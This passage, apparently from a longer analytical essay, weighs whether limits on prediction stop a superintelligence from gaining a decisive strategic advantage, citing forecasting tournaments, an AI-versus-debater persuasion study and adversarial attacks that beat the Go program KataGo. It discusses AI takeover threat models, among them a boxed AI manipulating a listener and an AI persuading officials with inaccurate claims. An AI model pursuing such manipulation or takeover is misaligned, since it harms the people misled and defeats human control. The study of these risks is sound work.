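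Barak and Edelman take part of their evidence from the tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists 1.0, but the heads of large companies scored 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. If long-term leadership depended mainly on processing information, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, about 3 standard deviations above average.

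Heninger and Johnson think the argument needs correcting. Chaos reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence, but it doesn't make the best possible performance easy to reach, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is hard. If chief executives also need charm, companies may accept less intelligence to get it, which would explain the Swedish scores equally well. Heninger and Johnson doubt that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

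The scores also show only who gets these jobs, not how much better a cleverer mayor does the job, and they don't cover abilities outside the human range. A commenter under the essay objects that, as with the logical limits, one workable strategy would be enough for an AI. Barak and Edelman say only that their claims are more likely true than false.

Even if they are right about long-term strategy, a decisive strategic advantage might come from short-term skills such as hacking and weapons research, the skills they expect AI to have. They answer that the defenders will have AI with the same skills. Whether that is enough depends on how far the defenders' tools lag behind, and chaos theory has no bearing on that.

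### Playing pinball well

Planners can keep away from what they can't predict, as expert pinball players do. These players do well without predicting 12 bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it rarely goes near the chaotic part of the board. Heninger describes this himself, yet he also writes that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan to perform consistently well. A reviewer of his post quotes Gwern's reply that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until they get too tired.

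Chaos rules out some plans. Heninger and Johnson mention a story, which they had heard but never seen in print, about an AI locked in a box. The AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in his next conversation, and this sets off a chain of events that ends with the AI in control of factories. No intelligence could predict such a chain. An AI that could watch events and intervene at each stage would have a much better chance of succeeding.

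Repeated correction greatly reduces the need for prediction. Suppose a machine can nudge the pinball after every bounce, and its camera is accurate to 0.1 millimetres. The error grows to 0.5 millimetres by the next disc, where the machine measures again and brings it back to 0.1. It could keep the ball on course for a thousand bounces, although without corrections the same camera would let it predict only about three. A comment on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* gives real examples. In fusion reactors, fast control systems confine plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. A pendulum will balance upside down, without any prediction, if a motor vibrates its pivot fast enough. The commenter concludes that speed, good prediction and powerful intervention can partly replace one another.

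Control of this kind requires continuous access. One commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* offers mild reassurance about weakly superintelligent systems, suggesting that if an AI had to keep correcting its influence over someone, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear that person's mind. A government could similarly limit an AI's control by cutting it off from sensors and communications, if the government knew this was necessary.

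An agent that can neither avoid nor control chaos may still know the odds. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it makes money because it knows how often each number comes up. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the odds also change unpredictably. If that is true of wars or markets, an agent that relied on past frequencies could be badly wrong.

Chaos limits people too, and they still carry out complicated plans. Showing that a superintelligence could do little better would require showing that people have already found most of the usable regularity in the world. Weather forecasting gives a reason to doubt that they have. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz and others were sceptical that anyone could forecast well from past records, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that doing so would take about 10³⁰ years of data, but neural networks did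 it with about 40 years.

### How far people are from the limit

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), the AI researcher Kaj Sotala asks how close human forecasters come to the limits of prediction. He is responding to the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who had argued that accumulating uncertainty limits how intelligent anything can be. Sotala accepts that there are limits, but sees no reason why they should lie near the human level. The size of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs restrict human intelligence, and neither has anything to do with how predictable the world is.

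His best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The most successful amateurs predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted them 100 days ahead. If chaos had limited the weaker forecasters, tripling the horizon would have required an enormous increase in precision, such as raising the error ratio Δ/δ from 100 to a million. The better forecasters had no such advantage in measurement, so the others must have been failing to use available information.

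Sotala also describes a professor who used three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. The professor was right about most of it, but he expected unemployment to rise faster than it did because he hadn't foreseen how reluctant the government would be to close failing factories. Sotala reports that people can usually handle only about three factors and six steps in their heads, whereas an AI could add the government's caution as a fourth factor and run the model again. He concludes that AI could predict substantially better than people, and that in practice the limits of prediction don't limit its abilities much.

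The tournaments support the first conclusion better than the second, because they show that most people forecast less well than the best human forecasters, but not how much better than the best it is possible to do. On some questions, almost no improvement may be possible. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, ask how anyone could have foreseen the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had each been female.

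Sotala therefore expects an AI to react to events faster and better than its opponents, rather than to write a complete plan for world conquest in advance. Kahneman and Klein name poker and warfare as activities in which outcomes are very uncertain but the best moves reliably improve the chance of success.

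## What measurements show about advantage without complete knowledge

If people already forecast and persuade about as well as anything could, a superintelligence would gain little from being better at either. Researchers have begun to measure how much room for improvement there is by comparing AI systems with expert forecasters, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Others have found gaps in the knowledge of a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, and used them to beat it.

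### The claim that people are near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that we should worry less about intelligence than about power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but their tools let them alter the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they compare AI systems with people who use AI. They accept that machines far outplay people at chess, where fast calculation wins, but they think speed matters in few other areas. Where it does, as in running a nuclear reactor, they argue that people can automate the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

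"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people are already close to the limit in forecasting and persuasion because most of the remaining error is irreducible. It predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

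A common way to score a forecast shows what irreducible error is. If an event has probability *p* and a forecaster gives it probability *f*, the average squared error is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Suppose a candidate has a 0.7 chance of winning. Someone who always says 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, a trained forecaster who says 0.6 has 0.22, and a perfect forecaster who says 0.7 still has 0.21. The trained forecaster can therefore reduce her error by at most 0.01.

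But the figure of 0.7 depends on the evidence available. Suppose a machine reads a thousand local newspapers and learns enough to put the chance at 0.9 in six such elections out of ten, and at 0.4 in the other four. The average chance is still 0.7, but the machine's error falls to 0.15. Chaos may make some evidence permanently unavailable, but anyone with enough time can read other evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore depends partly on how much useful evidence human forecasters leave unread.

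### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

AI forecasting improved quickly in 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting competitions, launched a continuing comparison of AI models with people. Its professional forecasters were still ahead, but it projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had probably matched the best human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants.

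These systems are language models with extra software for research. In some, models from different companies gather data and debate the answer. Their main strength seems to be how much they can read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour, it can do research that would take the forecaster a week. The forecaster had expected AI's poorer judgement to hold it back, but now thinks people often use judgement only because they lack time for the analysis.

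A tournament is an imperfect test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. *Tetlock Among the Machines* calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The questions aren't all geopolitical, and the entrants aren't mainly teams of trained people. Matching people's scores is also different from meaningfully outperforming them. We would expect about equal scores if people and machines had both reached the limit of what anyone can predict, but also if machines were in the process of overtaking people.

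There is some reason to expect the machines to improve further. They still can't open some web pages that people can read, which should be fairly easy to fix, and they are sometimes overconfident or apply probability wrongly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. The tournament results so far don't support that claim for forecasting, though the prediction looks much less safe than it did in 2025.

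Betting markets offer another measure, because bettors compete with one another. The Hindustan Times article reports that the company FutureSearch had gained 6 per cent since June on $100,000 of bets chosen with its AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer of Preseen turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months, multiplying the stake by about 55,000. If a million unskilled gamblers kept staking everything at fair odds, about 18 could do as well by luck, so one such success is weak evidence of skill. The edge may also be temporary. Summer's co-founder expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon, and they would then be betting mainly against each other.

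### Forecasts that a planner can use

A strategist needs to forecast what would happen under each of her options, as the general does when she chooses between attacking in the north and in the south. The tournaments used a different kind of forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls the strategist's kind conditional, and reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier. Experts there think AI has improved since but still trails the best human forecasters.

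Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose generals attack in the south mainly when they have good information about the enemy. Southern attacks will then succeed more often than northern ones, and a forecaster will correctly say that an attack is more likely to succeed if it is in the south. But a general without that information would gain nothing by moving her attack there. She needs to know what her choice would cause, and nobody has yet shown that AI systems are good at predicting the effects of such choices.

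AI forecasters can practice on past events in a way that people can't. Their owners can give them only the data available before an event, ask for a forecast, compare it with what happened, and try again with different instructions. People can't do this because they can't forget how the event turned out. This partly answers the earlier worry that an agent planning to seize power would have no independent trials on which to base its confidence, since it could test its forecasts on thousands of past events. However, none of those events would be an attempt by an AI to take over the world, and the agent's own arrival might change how people behaved.

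### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Participants were randomly assigned a human or an AI persuader and weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

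The researchers tried to give the human experts a good chance. They recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, and all had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's ratings, compared with the control group.

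| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | about 12.9 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Afterward they made about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. After allowing for chance, no individual human persuader did better than the AI average.

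The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasion. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed matters in few areas. The debaters were close to the limit for someone typing at human speed, which doesn't apply to a machine.

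Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. So an AI didn't need to be right about everything to persuade people.

### Donations, self-interest and the months afterwards

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company competed with an AI to raise money for Save the Children. The company had already raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Each person they tried to persuade could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

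Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned this kind of test when discussing an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus. They pointed out that people often donate to charity voluntarily, so such tests need not show that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. The objection applies even more strongly when only £1 is at stake. The experiments therefore refute the broader claim that people are near the limit of persuasion in general, but they don't test the narrower prediction about self-interest. Nor do they refute Weisiger's view that no message will make people act against their core interests.

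The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect reliably. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. To have lasting influence, an AI might have to keep talking to people, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

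Other features of the experiments could favour the AI. The participants were paid to pay attention, and the persuaders were strangers. A friend or a doctor might do better than a champion debater. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers or use text from an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI should be compared with people who have such help, and in a typed conversation a person could match the AI by sending its messages.

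### A champion with a blind spot

These results suggest that machines can outdo experts while knowing only a little more, or just by delivering their knowledge faster. But a machine could also be far better than people on average and still have a gap that opponents can exploit, as has happened in Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by completely surrounding it. KataGo, a free program, learned by playing many games against itself and became much stronger than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat KataGo. It could play against a fixed copy of KataGo and get the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but it couldn't see the numbers inside the network.

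Training their first attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker got KataGo to end the game too early, and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. A simple rule against passing too soon stopped it completely. The researchers then used about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation to train another attacker against the repaired program. This one exploits a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

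Looking further ahead helps KataGo only somewhat. Go programmers measure look-ahead in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The attacker used 600 visits, and KataGo's results were as follows:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| 4,096, already far above human level | 97 per cent |
| 1 million | 82 per cent |
| 10 million | 72 per cent |

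At the highest setting, KataGo examined nearly 17,000 times as many positions as its opponent, and would have needed more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but they clearly show that the weakness remains even when KataGo does a great deal of calculation.

Amateur Go players easily beat the attacker, although it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. It has learned almost nothing except how to defeat one opponent. One of the researchers, a strong player, studied its games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

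### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games in one test against the retrained program, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. But after more training, a modified attacker won 47 per cent of games against the retrained program when it used 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. One was the developers' own training, which by then included many more ring positions. Another was an arms race of nine rounds, in which an attacker looked for a new weakness and KataGo learned to resist it. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program on a different kind of neural network, a transformer, in case the old design was to blame. They trained new attackers against each, and the defenders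 used 65,536 visits per move:

| Defence | Games a new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56 per cent |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42 per cent |
| A transformer trained from scratch | 78 per cent |

The defences helped, since the original attacker had won more often even against much more look-ahead. Defending against an attack that doesn't change also takes little computing. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But KataGo seemed to learn each version of the trick separately. People can see that the versions are alike and easily explain to a beginner how to avoid them all. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, KataGo's developer points out that even the attack on the transformer uses a ring of stones.

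Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness. One attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. This attack works less well when KataGo searches further ahead. *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own account, reports a similar decline for a ring attack on the same version, from a win rate of 65 per cent at 4,096 visits to 27 per cent at 65,536. KataGo's developers have had more than two years to improve it since the last of these tests, so the current version may be harder to beat.

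Changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it. If a program plays only against copies of itself, its games may never expose a mistake that all the copies make. This supports the earlier suggestion that copies of a superintelligence would share blind spots.

### A gap that somebody had to find

KataGo's weakness looks like the result of a diagonal argument. The attack is tailored to one player, as each of Legg's impossible sequences is tailored to one predictor, and generally weaker players handle it easily. The three computers that each failed on a question about their own display had the same pattern of errors.

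The cause is different, though, because whether a ring of stones is about to die is a fact about the board and doesn't depend on what KataGo believes. Go is also finite if the rules forbid repeating a position, so a perfect strategy exists, even though the roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions are too many for any computer to check. Nobody could exploit a program that followed that strategy. No theorem implies that every future Go program must have a weakness like KataGo's, whereas somebody could always write another G for any accurate system that checks programs.

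A diagonal argument also gives a recipe that can't fail, whereas the Go researchers had to search for attacks and sometimes found little. One of their attackers won 81 per cent of games against the program from the arms race when the program used 512 visits, but its win rate stopped rising at 4 per cent when the program used 4,096. When a search does succeed, though, exploiting the gap can take much less computation than exploiting a diagonal one. Legg's recipe requires running the whole predictor at every step. The Go attacker predicted KataGo's replies from KataGo's network alone, ignoring its look-ahead, and still beat a version that looked ahead ten million times.

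People who hoped to exploit such weaknesses in a superintelligence would need something to practise on. KataGo had been public since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before they did. They found the weaknesses by training another AI against a copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its defeats. A superintelligence might refuse to give anyone a copy, and it might change its play after losing once. Withholding copies wouldn't fully protect it, because related systems can share a weakness. Without further training, the attacker that had learned only from KataGo won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A person who understood the idea behind the attack did much better than the attacker.

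KataGo also isn't a superintelligence, since it is superhuman at only one game and can't take advice that a beginner would understand. A superintelligence might notice the ring or listen to somebody who described it. The experiments show that a system with great average skill can still make a simple, fatal mistake, but we can't infer from them how often a more general mind would make one.

### From a skill to control of the world

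None of these experiments measured a contest for world domination, which is what a decisive strategic advantage would have to win. How much a better persuader gains depends on the plan. Suppose a skilled person has a 20 per cent chance of getting any one official to cooperate, and an AI has a 30 per cent chance. These figures are invented, but the ratio is close to the AI's lead over the champion debaters. If there are nine officials who decide independently, the chances are:

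| What the plan requires | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the nine | 87 per cent | 96 per cent |
| At least five of the nine | 2 per cent | 10 per cent |
| All nine | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 50,000 |

If the plan needs only one of the nine officials, a person would probably succeed too, and if it needs all nine, even the AI is almost certain to fail. The AI's greater skill matters most when the plan needs a majority, and even then it fails nine times out of ten. An official who refuses might also warn the others, which participants in the persuasion experiments had no reason to do. But an AI that could talk to a million officials, soldiers and voters at once wouldn't be limited to nine.

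The advantage may also go to whoever controls the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if rival campaigns all had access to the most persuasive AI, the companies supplying it could influence the result by deciding which positions it would argue for. Such a company could gain power over public opinion without knowing more than anyone else about the issues. However, it would need permission to reach people through phones and websites, which a government or a rival platform could withhold.

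Forecasting tournaments involve almost no active opposition, since predicting the Pope's travels doesn't change where he goes. In Go, an opponent can prepare for a particular player, as an enemy can in war. But a commander can't play thousands of practice games against a copy of the enemy, and has to exploit a blind spot before the enemy learns to correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret. That secrecy makes the skills most relevant to a decisive strategic advantage among the hardest for outsiders to measure.
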